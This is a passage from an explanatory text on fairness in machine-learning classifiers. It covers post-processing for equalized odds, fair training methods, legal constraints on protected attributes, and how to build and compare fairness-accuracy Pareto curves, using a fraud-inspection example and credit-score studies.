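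At each FPR, the highest TPR that all groups can share is the lowest of the groups' best TPRs. The group that the score predicts worst therefore limits the TPR for every group. Hardt and colleagues see this as an advantage, because an organization can regain accuracy by collecting better data about that group. They recommend investing in better features and data first, and post-processing only when that is no longer an option.

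### When post-processing is close to the best possible

Hardt and colleagues proved that post-processing produces the best classifier satisfying equalized odds if the starting score is Bayes optimal, meaning that it equals the true probability of the outcome given everything known about the person, including their group. Otherwise, post-processing might miss a better fair classifier, because it starts from a model trained without regard to fairness.

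This is because post-processing the Bayes optimal score, using only the score and the group, can match the error rates of any fair classifier, even one that uses all the agency's data in some complicated way. For each person, the agency would pick a random member of the same group with the same score and copy the fair classifier's decision for that second person. The two people are equally likely to have committed fraud, so the swap changes neither the FPR nor the TPR.

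Real scores only approximate the true probabilities, so Hardt and colleagues also proved a bound:

expected loss after post-processing ≤ lowest expected loss under equalized odds + 2√2 × d.

The loss is the average cost of errors, with each error costing at most 1. For each group, outcome and threshold, the share of people above the threshold may differ between the actual score and the Bayes optimal one, and d is the largest such difference. If d is 1 percentage point, post-processing adds at most 2.8 points to the loss of the best fair classifier. If d is 10 points, the limit is 28 points, which is too loose to be reassuring. The theorem also doesn't limit how much accuracy the best fair classifier gives up.

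### Where post-processing fails

In *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017) constructed cases where the starting model isn't close to a Bayes optimal score and post-processing fails badly. Their first example has two yes-or-no features, one of which is the person's group. For illustration, suppose half the population has committed fraud, group membership matches the outcome for 95% of people, and the other feature matches it for 90%. Among people with the same outcome, the other feature is unrelated to group membership.

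The most accurate classifier ignores the second feature, flags everyone in one group and nobody in the other, and is wrong about 5% of people. Its flags depend only on group, so post-processing can equalize the error rates only by making decisions unrelated to fraud, which are wrong half the time. A classifier that used only the second feature would satisfy equalized odds and be wrong 10% of the time.

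The agency could have avoided the problem by using a score. The true probabilities of fraud are 99.4% or 67.9% in the first group, depending on the second feature, and 32.1% or 0.6% in the other. With a threshold of 80% in the first group and 20% in the other, the agency would recover the second feature exactly. The first example is therefore consistent with Hardt and colleagues' theorem, and it shows how much information a model can lose when it outputs only a yes or a no.

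The second example shows that training a score isn't always enough. A linear model limited to one of the two features uses group membership, so post-processing again has no other information to use. The result has a squared error of 0.25, no better than guessing 50% for everyone, while the best fair model of the same kind has a squared error of at most 0.09 with these numbers.

Woodworth and colleagues conclude that training must take fairness into account. They propose training a roughly fair model on half the data and then post-processing it with the other half. But their conclusion is based on artificial cases in which group membership predicts the outcome better than anything else. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, suggest that post-processing alone didn't fail in this way on the real tabular datasets they tested, perhaps because modern methods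 produce scores close to Bayes optimal on such data.

### Credit scores

Hardt and colleagues tried their method on 301,536 TransUnion credit scores from 2003, which they treated as FICO scores, the standard American measure of creditworthiness. The scores ran from 300 to 850, and the groups were Asian, Black, Hispanic and white people. A positive outcome meant that the person did not default. Someone defaulted if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account over the following 18 to 24 months. A positive prediction meant that the person would be given a loan.

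They imagined a lender that profits from a loan only if the borrower has at least an 82% chance of not defaulting. For this lender, a loan to someone who defaults costs 82/18, or about 4.6, times as much as refusing someone who would have repaid. They then found the most profitable thresholds under each of five rules:

| Rule | Thresholds | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | One for each group | 100% |
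| Race-blind | The same for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | One for each group | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | Two for each group, with a random choice between them | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | One for each group | 69.8% |

The race-blind rule costs almost nothing in profit, but it made loans much harder to get for Black people who would not have defaulted than for white people who would not have. Equal opportunity removes that difference at a cost of 7.2% of the maximum profit. Equalized odds costs 19.8%, mainly because the scores predicted default best for white people. Under equal opportunity, the lender can use that extra accuracy to turn down more white applicants who would default. Equalized odds rules this out because white defaulters would then have a lower FPR than other defaulters. Equalized odds also makes the lender more cautious, so in every group, people who would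 repay find it slightly harder to get a loan.

The order of these costs is more informative than their size. Hardt and colleagues counted a default on any account because such defaults are more common, which makes the difference between the criteria easier to see. At the usual cutoff score of 620, a borrower has an 18% chance of defaulting on at least one account, but only about a 2% chance of defaulting on a given new loan. A real lender's losses would depend on its own costs and borrowers.

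### Adding fairness to training

*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) turns the search for a fair classifier into a series of ordinary training problems. The method trains a model repeatedly and changes the weight given to each kind of error between rounds.

It starts from a list of constraints. For equalized odds, each group's FPR and TPR must stay within a chosen slack of the rates for the whole population. Each constraint has a price, which determines how strongly the next round of training will discourage a violation. The method then repeats these steps:

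1. Convert the current prices into a cost for each possible decision about each person in the training data.
2. Train a classifier that minimizes the total cost.
3. Measure the classifier's error rates, and raise the prices of the constraints it violates.
4. Stop when neither a new classifier nor a change in prices would improve the average of the rounds so far by more than a small preset amount.

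In the fraud example, A's FPR of 30% is above the overall 17.7%, and its TPR of 80% is above the overall 77.1%. Suppose the method puts a price of 0.1 on each of these two excesses and 0 on everything else. The change in the cost of flagging a person with a given group and outcome is

"A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification" trains a classifier to approximately satisfy equalized odds by solving a sequence of weighted classification problems. Each combination of group and true outcome has a multiplier, which rises when the classifier predicts positive too often for that group compared with everyone who has the same outcome, and falls when it does so too rarely. Each time the classifier is retrained, the multipliers change the penalty for predicting positive on an example by (multiplier for its group and outcome) / (share of the population with that group and outcome) − (sum of all groups'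 multipliers for that outcome) / (share of the population with that outcome).

Honest members of A are 25% of the population and honest people are 65%, so flagging an honest member of A costs an extra 0.1/0.25 − 0.1/0.65, or about 0.25. Flagging an honest member of B costs 0.1/0.65, or about 0.15, less than before. Doing the same for fraudsters gives these costs, all of which are 1 in ordinary training:

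| Error | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagging an honest person | 1.25 | 0.85 |
| Missing a fraudster | 0.89 | 1.29 |

The penalties push the next classifier to flag fewer people in A and more in B. If it goes too far, the penalties move back in the following round. The final product is the collection of classifiers from all rounds, from which the agency picks one at random for each decision. Its error rates are the averages over all rounds, and these settle down even if single rounds overshoot.

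Agarwal and colleagues train a classifier over many rounds, reweighting its errors each time to reduce violations of the fairness constraints, and then randomize among the resulting classifiers. They proved that, with enough rounds and data, this method comes close to the most accurate randomized classifier that meets the constraints and can be built from a given type of model. The proof assumes that each round finds the classifier with the lowest weighted error, which common training algorithms only approximate. Woodworth and colleagues proved that learning the best fair yes-or-no classifier is computationally hard in general, so the proof assumes away much of the difficulty. Error rates on new people can also differ from those in the training data, especially if few people in a group had one of the outcomes.

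The slack limits how far each group's rate can be from the overall rate, so two groups can differ by up to twice the slack, as *BiMi Sheets* (2025) notes for the version in AIF360. With a slack of 5 points and an overall FPR of 20%, one group's FPR could be 15% and another's 25%.

### Penalties and altered data

Many other training methods add a penalty for unfairness to the quantity that the model minimizes:

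prediction loss + λ × unfairness.

A larger λ puts more weight on fairness. Error rates are hard to use as penalties because they change only when someone's score crosses the threshold, so small adjustments to the model often have no effect on them. Penalty methods therefore use smoother measures. For example, MinDiff, which is available for Google's TensorFlow, penalizes differences between groups' score distributions. Developers generally can't tell in advance what error-rate gap a given λ will produce, so they train several models with different values of λ and compare them.

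Țifrea, Lahoti and colleagues (2023), in *FRAPPÉ*, avoided retraining the whole model by training a small correction that is added to its output. They trained the correction with the same unfairness penalty and a second penalty for moving far from the original predictions. For a family of simple models that includes linear and logistic regression, they proved that this has the same solution as training the model with the unfairness penalty from the start. Sakata and Fukuchi (2026), in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, instead trained a model whose internal features let later post-processing lose less accuracy, though they tested it on demographic parity rather than equalized odds.

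A developer can also alter the data and then train normally. *FairRR* (2024) randomly flips some recorded outcomes, at rates chosen to achieve equal opportunity or predictive equality. Suppose a developer relabels 20% of A's fraudsters as honest. A person in A with a true fraud probability of 62.5% now appears to have a 50% probability. A model that takes group as an input and learns the new probabilities will therefore flag people in A only if their true probability is above 62.5%, instead of 50%, so flipping labels has the same effect as raising A's threshold.

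This works only if the model learns the altered probabilities accurately. Other data methods reweight the training examples or relabel those near the decision boundary. Agarwal and colleagues found that the resulting models often still treated groups quite differently, though their tests of these methods concerned demographic parity. The general weakness is that changing the data doesn't directly control the errors of a model trained on it.

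### Using the protected attribute

Group-specific thresholds require an organization to know each person's group when it makes a decision. Țifrea and colleagues point out that organizations often can't collect this information from everyone. A lender, for example, may not be able to ask people for their ethnicity before scoring their credit.

In the United States, such thresholds are also illegal in much of hiring and lending. The U.S. Code's *§ 2000e–2* bars employers from using "different cutoff scores" on employment tests according to race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, lenders may not consider those characteristics in any aspect of a credit transaction, apart from limited exceptions such as special-purpose credit programs. An ordinary lender therefore couldn't adopt the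 race-specific thresholds in Hardt and colleagues' study.

The reductions approach and *FRAPPÉ* allow the group to be used during training but not for decisions. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, argue that this often treats groups differently anyway, through features related to group membership. They simulated an employer that had hired people purely for their work experience. Women had 5 years on average and men had 11, so the employer hired more men. When they trained a model to hire both sexes at similar rates, without giving it anyone's sex, it used hair length. It rejected some short-haired women whom a model trained without this constraint would have hired, and accepted some long-haired men in their place.

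Lipton and colleagues also proved that, if the true probabilities are known, group-specific thresholds are the most accurate way to equalize either selection rates or FPRs. Unlike the hair-length model, these thresholds always select the people in each group with the highest probability of a positive outcome. If the aim is to help a group, adjusting its threshold directly is fairer to its members than using irrelevant features.

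The CFPB's current rules also make the reply riskier for lenders. According to *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), a summary by the law firm Husch Blackwell, a rule that took effect in July 2026 removed liability for neutral practices that merely have unequal effects. But the CFPB still prohibits neutral criteria that serve as proxies for protected characteristics if someone designed or applied them "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people based on those characteristics. That wording might cover a model deliberately trained to equalize error rates through proxies.

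European law now makes it easier to use sensitive data for this purpose. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, a new article of the EU's AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems process such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias. The changes took effect on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. The deletion rule seems to suit training methods better than group-specific thresholds, which require knowing every new person's group for as long as the system is in use.

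Privacy restrictions make it harder to apply the thresholds than to choose them. Hardt and colleagues note that their method can work from aggregate statistics, without individual records. *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data* (2020) adapts the linear program to data in which a privacy mechanism has randomly changed some people's recorded group. If the original model doesn't use the altered group labels, the developer can estimate the true groups' error rates and choose probabilities that equalize them.

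### Deciding at random

After post-processing the fraud classifier's flags, the agency inspects about 161 people in B chosen by lottery. Fewer than 8% of them have committed fraud, and nothing in their records distinguishes them from the 619 whom the agency leaves alone. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) acknowledges that giving different decisions to people with the same features can seem unfair to them. *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (2024) points out that the same person may also get different decisions on different occasions.

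The agency could avoid giving the same person inconsistent answers by drawing one random number for each person and keeping it, but two identical people with different numbers could still get different answers. A score reduces the problem because the agency can limit the lottery to people with scores in the middle range. In the credit study, Hardt and colleagues chose thresholds that put as few people as possible in the lottery.

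A classifier usually can't satisfy equalized odds exactly without some randomness. If the agency uses only the fraud flags and doesn't randomize, it can match both error rates only by flagging everybody or nobody. If it accepts a small gap, it can come close to equalized odds by setting fixed thresholds on a score. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* recommends this for anyone who needs consistent decisions.

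A training method can also produce a single classifier instead of drawing at random from a collection. Agarwal and colleagues suggest training one classifier for each of many combinations of penalty weights and keeping the one that best balances accuracy and fairness. With two groups, equalized odds requires a search over only two weights, but with four groups it requires six, which they consider too much computation. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) instead fixes the weights from the end of training and trains one last classifier with them. To make its post-processing method deterministic, it gives each person the most probable label. Both versions may lose some accuracy or leave a small gap in error rates, though the post-processed classifier is nearly deterministic to begin with, so few of its decisions should change.

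## How is a fairness-accuracy curve built from Pareto-efficient points?

A fairness-accuracy curve shows the highest accuracy available at each size of error-rate gap. To build one, a developer produces many classifiers, measures the accuracy and gap of each, and discards every classifier that another dominates. One classifier dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. The remaining classifiers are called Pareto-efficient, and they form the curve.

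In many pairs of classifiers, neither dominates the other. A classifier with 82% accuracy and a gap of 20 percentage points is more accurate but less fair than one with 74% accuracy and a gap of 2 points. Choosing between them requires judging how much accuracy a smaller gap is worth.

### Filtering the candidates

The procedure has five steps:

1. Produce many candidate models.
2. Measure the accuracy and the error-rate gap of each.
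3. Sort the models by gap, from smallest to largest, with the more accurate model first if two gaps are equal.
4. Go down the list, keeping a model only if it is more accurate than every model above it.
5. Plot the remaining models and join the points.

Step 4 works because every model higher on the list has a gap at least as small. Here are seven invented models, with gaps in percentage points:

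| Model | FPR gap | FNR gap | Larger gap | Accuracy | Efficient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 74% | Yes |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 73% | No, model 1 dominates it |
| 3 | 10 | 9 | 10 | 76% | Yes |
| 4 | 12 | 2 | 12 | 75.5% | No, model 3 dominates it |
| 5 | 16 | 8 | 16 | 81% | Yes |
| 6 | 18 | 14 | 18 | 79% | No, model 5 dominates it |
| 7 | 20 | 6 | 20 | 82% | Yes |

The curve runs through models 1, 3, 5 and 7. A developer who can use only these models should join the points with steps, because no model lies between them. Straight lines are appropriate only if the developer can also choose between models at random.

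The table uses the larger of the two gaps, which is the equalized odds difference. Other measures make different models efficient:

| Measure of unfairness | Efficient models |
|---|---|
| Larger of the FPR and FNR gaps | 1, 3, 5, 7 |
| Mean of the two gaps | 1, 3, 4, 5, 7 |
| FNR gap alone | 1, 4, 7 |

Model 4 has a large FPR gap but a small FNR gap, so it becomes efficient when unfairness is measured as the mean of the two gaps. If only the FNR gap counts, model 7 dominates models 3 and 5, even though it has the largest FPR gap.

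### Producing the candidates

One way to produce candidates is to train a model repeatedly with different weights on an unfairness penalty. Wei and Niethammer (2020), in *The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front*, warn that evenly spaced weights often produce clumps of similar models, so they space theirs roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale. Training so many models takes a lot of computation. Taufiq, Ton and Liu (2024), in *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees*, cut it at least tenfold by training a single neural network that takes the weight as an extra input. They train it on many weights, so the developer can then trace the curve by changing that input. Sakata and Fukuchi note, however, that such a network may need to be about twice as wide to match separately trained models.

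A developer can also set a limit on the gap, find the most accurate model within it, and repeat for other limits. If the model outputs a score, the developer can do this by changing each group's threshold, without retraining. According to *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026), a developer can trace even the best curve that any model could reach by changing a single number that sets all the group thresholds.

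Another option is to vary settings that aren't meant to control fairness, such as the number of trees in a model or its learning rate. The same training algorithm can produce very different gaps under different settings. Cruz and Hardt trained each of 20 algorithms with 50 random choices of settings, which gave them 1,000 candidate models per dataset.

### The curve for the fraud classifier

To trace a curve, Cruz and Hardt replace the exact equalities in the linear program for equalized odds with a slack, r. The fraud agency still minimizes its expected errors by choosing how often to flag people whom the classifier did or didn't flag (a₁ and a₀ in A, b₁ and b₀ in B), but the two constraints become

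- −r ≤ (0.3a₁ + 0.7a₀) − (0.1b₁ + 0.9b₀) ≤ r, for the FPR gap;
- −r ≤ (0.8a₁ + 0.2a₀) − (0.7b₁ + 0.3b₀) ≤ r, for the TPR gap.

Solving the program for several values of r gives the curve:

| Slack | Changes to the flags | FPR in A and B | TPR in A and B | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | None | 30%, 10% | 80%, 70% | 80.5% |
| 0.10 | Flag 1 in 9 of B's unflagged people | 30%, 20% | 80%, 73.3% | 76.8% |
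| 0.05 | Flag 1 in 6 of B's unflagged people | 30%, 25% | 80%, 75% | 75.0% |
| 0 | Flag 13 in 63 of B's unflagged people and clear 1 in 21 of A's flagged people | 28.6%, 28.6% | 76.2%, 76.2% | 73.1% |

Closing the FPR gap by one point adds about 7.3 errors if the agency flags more people in B, and 8.3 if it clears people in A. The program therefore starts by changing only decisions in B. Below a slack of 0.05, the TPR gap reaches its limit too, and the solution with the fewest errors also clears some people in A.

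Flagging nobody has a gap of zero and an accuracy of 65%. The exact equalized odds solution dominates it, with the same gap and an accuracy of 73.1%. If the agency refused to randomize, though, flagging nobody would be efficient, because the only other way to get a gap of zero would be to flag everybody, which is less accurate.

Dominance also depends on whose interests we compare. *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018) considers a classifier made fair by randomizing decisions in the group with fewer errors. If each group cares only about its own errors, the original classifier dominates the fair one, because the fair one makes one group worse off and doesn't benefit the other. This objection applies to the middle two rows of the table. With a slack of 0.05, no decision in A changes, while accuracy in B falls from 86% to 75%.

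### Why a weighted sum misses some models

Among the seven invented models, model 3 lies in a dent in the curve. A straight line from model 1 to model 5 passes through 78% accuracy at a gap of 10 points, and model 3 has only 76%. Suppose a developer gives each model a score of

accuracy − w × gap,

with both in percentage points, and picks the highest. Model 7 wins if w is below 0.25, model 5 if it is between 0.25 and 0.5, and model 1 if it is above 0.5. At 0.5, models 1 and 5 both score 73, but model 3 scores 71. No weight selects model 3, although it is the most accurate model with a gap of at most 10 points. A developer who set that limit directly would find it.

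Wei and Niethammer point out that most methods for training fair models minimize a weighted sum of this kind. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026) gives a small example with three efficient policies, of which a weighted sum can find only two. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives a more extreme case, in which the cost is cos x, the quantity to limit is sin x, and x lies between 0 and π/2. The possible combinations form a quarter circle that bulges away from the origin. If the limit on sin x is 0.6, the lowest possible cost is 0.8. But minimizing cos x + c sin x always gives an end of the curve, with sin x equal to 1 if c is below 1 and 0 if c is above 1.

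Weights can be hard to use even when the curve has no dents. In the fraud example, suppose the agency adds a penalty to the number of errors for each point of gap. If the penalty is 7.3 errors per point, the best choice is to leave the flags alone, with a gap of 20 points, but if it is 7.7, the best choice is to eliminate the gap. An agency that wanted a gap of 10 points would have trouble getting it by adjusting the penalty, but could set the slack to 0.10.

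Ramirez and colleagues therefore recommend constraints for non-negotiable requirements. They add that a stated limit is easier to enforce because anyone can check whether a model meets it, while lowering a penalty weight may look like routine tuning. They accept that penalties can suit softer preferences.

### Filling dents by randomizing

A developer can also fill the dent by using model 5 for a randomly chosen four-sevenths of people and model 1 for the rest. The mixture has an accuracy of 78% and a gap of at most 10 points, so it dominates model 3. The gap would be below 10 points if the two models' gaps were in opposite directions, because they would partly cancel.

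Allowing randomization removes any dents in the curve, so Agarwal and colleagues search over random mixtures of classifiers. *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* gives an example under demographic parity where the best fair classifier is wrong half the time without randomization and three-eighths of the time with it. According to *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* (2018), a developer with m constraints needs to mix at most m + 1 models.

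Developers who can't randomize can still find model 3 without setting a limit on the gap. Wei and Niethammer use the Chebyshev method, which calculates how far each model falls short of the highest available accuracy and the smallest available gap, weights the two shortfalls, and selects the model whose larger weighted shortfall is smallest. The best values here are 82% accuracy and a gap of 2 points. If a point of accuracy counts 1.5 times as much as a point of gap, the larger weighted shortfall is 12 for model 1, 9 for model 3, 14 for model 5 and 18 for model 7, so the method selects model 3. Any efficient model can be selected with some choice of weights, but the method can also select a model that equals another on one measure and is worse on the other.

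### Comparing two curves

The simplest way to compare two methods is to set the largest acceptable gap and see which method is more accurate within it. Suppose a rival method offers one model, with an accuracy of 79% and a gap of 6 points. If the largest acceptable gap is 10 points, the rival is 3 percentage points more accurate than model 3. If it is 16 points, model 5 is 2 percentage points more accurate than the rival. Which method is better therefore depends on the gap the user can accept.

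Researchers often want a single number for the whole curve, and many use the hypervolume. With two measures, this is the area that a curve dominates, up to a reference point with low accuracy and a large gap. If every point on one curve is dominated by some point on another, the second curve has the larger area. But a larger area doesn't prove that a curve is better everywhere, and the ranking can depend on the reference point:

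| Reference point | Area for the seven models | Area for the rival |
|---|---|---|
| 70% accuracy, 20-point gap | 112 | 126 |
| 70% accuracy, 30-point gap | 232 | 216 |

Moving the reference point to 30 gives the seven models credit for their high accuracy at large gaps, which may not matter to someone who would never accept such gaps. Researchers have no standard reference point. *FairRF* adds 0.5 to the worst value that any method produced on each measure, while *Learning Pareto Stationary Fronts via Single-Pass Backpropagation* (2026) adds 0.05. *Controllable Pareto Trade-off between Fairness and Accuracy* (2025) uses a reference point that favors fairness, on the grounds that fairness is harder to optimize, and reports that its own method then scored best. A reader should check whether such a result holds with a different reference point.

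The area also doesn't reflect a method's bad models, because filtering removes them. Sakata and Fukuchi therefore add an "inverted" hypervolume, which measures how far a method's worst results fall from the ideal corner, so lower is better. They tested classifiers that predict from a photograph whether someone is at least 30, using demographic parity as the fairness measure. FairBiNN, a rival method, had a slightly larger ordinary area than theirs (0.89 vs. 0.86), but also a larger inverted area (0.26 vs. 0.10). FairBiNN's best models were very good, but a user who picked a setting without checking the result could get a poor model.

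### Choosing models on the test data

Developers usually train models on one part of their data, choose among them on a second part, the validation set, and measure the chosen models on a third, the test set. If they filter on the test set instead, they will tend to keep models that scored well there by chance. Suppose 50 models all have a true FPR gap of 20 points, and the test set has 500 honest people in A and 800 in B. If the models' chance errors were independent, the smallest measured gap would average about 15 points. These errors are usually correlated when all the models are tested on the same people, so the real effect would be smaller.

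Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, show that models that are efficient on validation data can dominate one another on test data. Using test results to drop the dominated models makes the method look better than it is, because a user could not have known which models to avoid. It also rewards methods that return as many models as possible. Wei and Niethammer filter their candidates by test results, and *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025) does the same before calculating areas.

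Feurer and colleagues instead choose models on validation data and calculate two areas on the test data, an optimistic one from the best of the chosen models and a pessimistic one from the worst. They tried this on a German credit dataset, with precision and TPR as the two goals. When they increased the number of random settings from 200 to 500, the validation area of one type of model rose from 0.643 to 0.656, but the pessimistic test area fell from 0.606 to 0.572. The longer search seemed to find better models, but some of them did worse on new data.

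### Ignoring uncertainty

Even a correctly chosen curve is only an estimate. Taufiq and colleagues evaluated one model on two random test samples from the COMPAS data and got two different curves. One curve had clearly larger gaps than the other at accuracies between 62% and 66%, and a reader could have mistaken this for a difference between methods.

They recommend drawing a confidence band around the curve. If a model's gap lies above the band, a fairer model of the same type with at least the same accuracy probably exists. If it lies inside the band, chance could explain the difference. One ingredient is an interval for accuracy, which they can calculate with Hoeffding's inequality:

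measured accuracy ± √(ln(2/α) / 2n),

where n is the number of people tested and α is the permitted chance of error. With 2,000 people and an α of 5%, the margin is 3 points. The intervals around the fraud example's accuracies of 76.8% and 75.0% would therefore overlap, although a direct comparison on the same people would be more precise.

Economists and statisticians have also developed related methods for studying the frontier. *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Liu and Molinari, 2024) provides a test of whether an existing algorithm has a less discriminatory alternative. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) extends this work to cases where outcomes are known only for selected people, as when an agency inspects only those it flags. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Fallah, Jordan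 and Ulichney, 2025) derives error limits that hold along the whole curve and finds that limited data can affect the groups unequally.

### Comparing methods on unequal terms

Cruz and Hardt identify two mistakes that have made post-processing look worse than it is. The first is to compare exact post-processing with methods that only approximately equalize error rates. A rival to the fraud agency's method might reach 74.5% accuracy with an error-rate gap of 5 points. Post-processing reaches 75.0% when allowed the same gap (a slack of 0.05), but 73.1% when it must equalize error rates exactly.

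The second mistake is to compare methods that start from different models. If a fairness method reaches 77% accuracy with a gap of 5 points, its advantage over the agency's 75.0% may come from a better underlying model. Cruz and Hardt check this by "unprocessing." They take the fair model's scores and choose the group thresholds that give the highest accuracy, with no limit on the gap, which shows how accurate the underlying model is. They can then post-process the same scores to a gap of 5 points and see whether the accuracy matches the original 77%.

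### Treating one curve as a universal limit

A curve shows what a particular set of models can do. The fraud agency's curve assumes that it has only yes-or-no flags. If it also had the underlying score, with possible thresholds of 50 and 60 in A and 20, 50 and 80 in B, the curve would be higher:

| Slack | Accuracy with flags only | Accuracy with the score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 80.5% | 81.0% |
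| 0.10 | 76.8% | 80.5% |
| 0.05 | 75.0% | 78.9% |
| 0 | 73.1% | 76.5% |

With flags only, halving the gap from 20 points to 10 lowers accuracy by 3.7 points. With the score, the agency can halve the gap without losing accuracy compared with the original classifier, by using a threshold of 60 in A and 50 in B. More informative data or a better model could raise the curve further.

Chai, Lu and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking Pareto Frontier*, object to treating a post-processing curve as the limit for a type of model, because other methods sometimes do better. They instead calculate an upper limit by looking for the TPRs and FPRs that would give the highest accuracy at each gap, assuming that no group's accuracy can exceed what ordinary training achieves.

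This limit can be far too loose. With the fraud classifier's accuracies of 75% in group A and 86% in group B, it allows equalized odds without any loss of accuracy, with an overall accuracy of 80.5%, an FPR of 6.7% and a TPR of 56.7% in both groups. But at an FPR of 6.7% in group A, the agency's score gives a TPR of only about 23%. The assumption behind the limit can also fail in the other direction. Cruz and Hardt found that some fairness methods were more accurate on test data than ordinarily trained models of the same type.

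## What determines the shape of the fairness-accuracy frontier?

Better models can raise a fairness-accuracy curve, but only up to a limit. Suppose the fraud agency knew every person's true probability of fraud, given everything in its records. It would still make mistakes, because people with identical records sometimes behave differently, and it might still have to give up accuracy to narrow an error-rate gap. The best curve it could achieve would then depend only on the population and the records.

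### The best possible fair classifier

If fairness doesn't matter, the most accurate rule is to flag everyone whose probability of fraud is at least 50%. Statisticians call this the Bayes-optimal classifier. If the agency must also limit the TPR gap, the best rule still compares each probability with a threshold, but each group has its own. When A has the higher TPR, the thresholds are:

- in A, 1 / (2 − λ/s_A);
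- in B, 1 / (2 + λ/s_B).

Here s_A is the share of the whole population who are fraudsters in A (25%), s_B is the share who are fraudsters in B (10%), and λ is the weight the agency gives to the gap.

These thresholds minimize the sum of the error rate and λ times the TPR gap. Flagging someone with a fraud probability of p changes the expected number of errors by 1 − 2p, because it adds a false positive with probability 1 − p and avoids a missed fraudster with probability p. It also changes the expected TPR gap, widening it by p/500 if the person is in A and narrowing it by p/200 if the person is in B. The agency should flag the person only if the two effects together lower the sum. Because B has fewer fraudsters, catching one more raises its TPR by more, so its threshold moves faster as λ grows.

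To trace the frontier, suppose that the agency's score captures everything in its records, and add a threshold of 65 in B to the ones used earlier. The probability of fraud in each band of scores is then:

| Group | Score | Fraudsters | Honest people | Probability of fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 and above | 350 | 100 | 77.8% |
| A | 50 to 60 | 50 | 50 | 50.0% |
| A | Below 50 | 100 | 350 | 22.2% |
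| B | 80 and above | 110 | 40 | 73.3% |
| B | 65 to 80 | 20 | 22 | 47.6% |
| B | 50 to 65 | 10 | 18 | 35.7% |
| B | 20 to 50 | 60 | 320 | 15.8% |
| B | Below 20 | 0 | 400 | 0% |

Raising λ lowers B's threshold past one band after another:

| λ | Threshold in A | Threshold in B | TPR in A and B | TPR gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 50.5% | 48.8% | 70%, 55% | 15 points | 81.0% |
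| 0.05 | 55.6% | 40.0% | 70%, 65% | 5 points | 80.9% |
| 0.10 | 62.5% | 33.3% | 70%, 70% | 0 | 80.5% |

Closing the first 10 points of the gap lowers accuracy by 0.1 points, or 0.01 per point, and the agency starts to close them when λ reaches 0.01. Closing the last 5 points lowers accuracy by 0.08 points each, and the agency closes them when λ reaches 0.08. So λ is the slope of the frontier. With a finer score, the agency would add people a few at a time and the frontier would look smooth.

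Equalized odds requires a second penalty, for the gap in false positive rates, and the best rule may then be partly random, as in Hardt and colleagues' method.

### Estimating the limit from probabilities alone

In *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, Mohit Sharma and colleagues estimate this curve using only each person's group and "soft label," the probability that the person's outcome is positive. They don't need people's features or a trained fair classifier. The November 2026 paper covers equal opportunity and demographic parity, but not equalized odds.

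The method uses one part of the data to estimate the thresholds for a given λ and another part to estimate the results. A flagged person with a 77.8% probability of fraud counts as 0.222 expected errors, as does an unflagged person with a 22.2% probability. A group's TPR is the sum of its flagged members' fraud probabilities divided by the sum for the whole group. The method then tries different values of λ to find points along the curve. For equal opportunity, the search never needs to go beyond the larger of s_A and s_B, which is 0.25 here. At that value, A's threshold is 100%.

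Sharma and colleagues proved that the estimates approach the true values as the number of labels grows. Halving the permitted error requires about four times as many labels, and a larger λ also requires more. These guarantees hold for a value of λ fixed in advance. The search sets its values of λ using the data, so the guarantees don't yet cover the whole curve it produces.

The tests used three sources of probabilities:

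- an artificial dataset with known probabilities;
- CIFAR-10H, a set of images that many people labeled, where the average of their answers served as the probability;
- the Adult income data, with probabilities from a logistic regression.

Over five runs, the estimated limit had lower error at each gap than the reductions method of Agarwal and colleagues and two other fairness methods, OxonFair and Fairret. It also varied least between runs. A fourth method, MIFPO, usually gave a lower curve for demographic parity. Sharma and colleagues explain that MIFPO calculates a different lower bound, which may be impossible for any classifier to reach.

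The Adult result is the weakest of the three, because the estimated limit is accurate only if the probabilities are. If a model gave a probability of 100% to everyone in A who scored above 60 and 0% to everyone else in A, the method would estimate that A's error could be zero, when the true minimum is 25%. So if the estimated curve lies below all the rivals, the rivals may have room to improve, or the model that supplied the probabilities may have been overconfident.

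### Plotting one group's errors against the other's

The economics paper *Algorithm Design* (Liang, Lu and colleagues, 2021) studies the same limit with a different graph, which plots one group's error against the other's. A group's error is its average loss. If every mistake counts equally, this is the share of the group that the algorithm gets wrong. For the original fraud classifier, it is 25% in A and 14% in B. An algorithm is more accurate if both errors are lower, and fairer if the absolute difference between them is smaller. It lies on the frontier if no other algorithm does at least as well on both errors and the difference, and better on at least one of the three.

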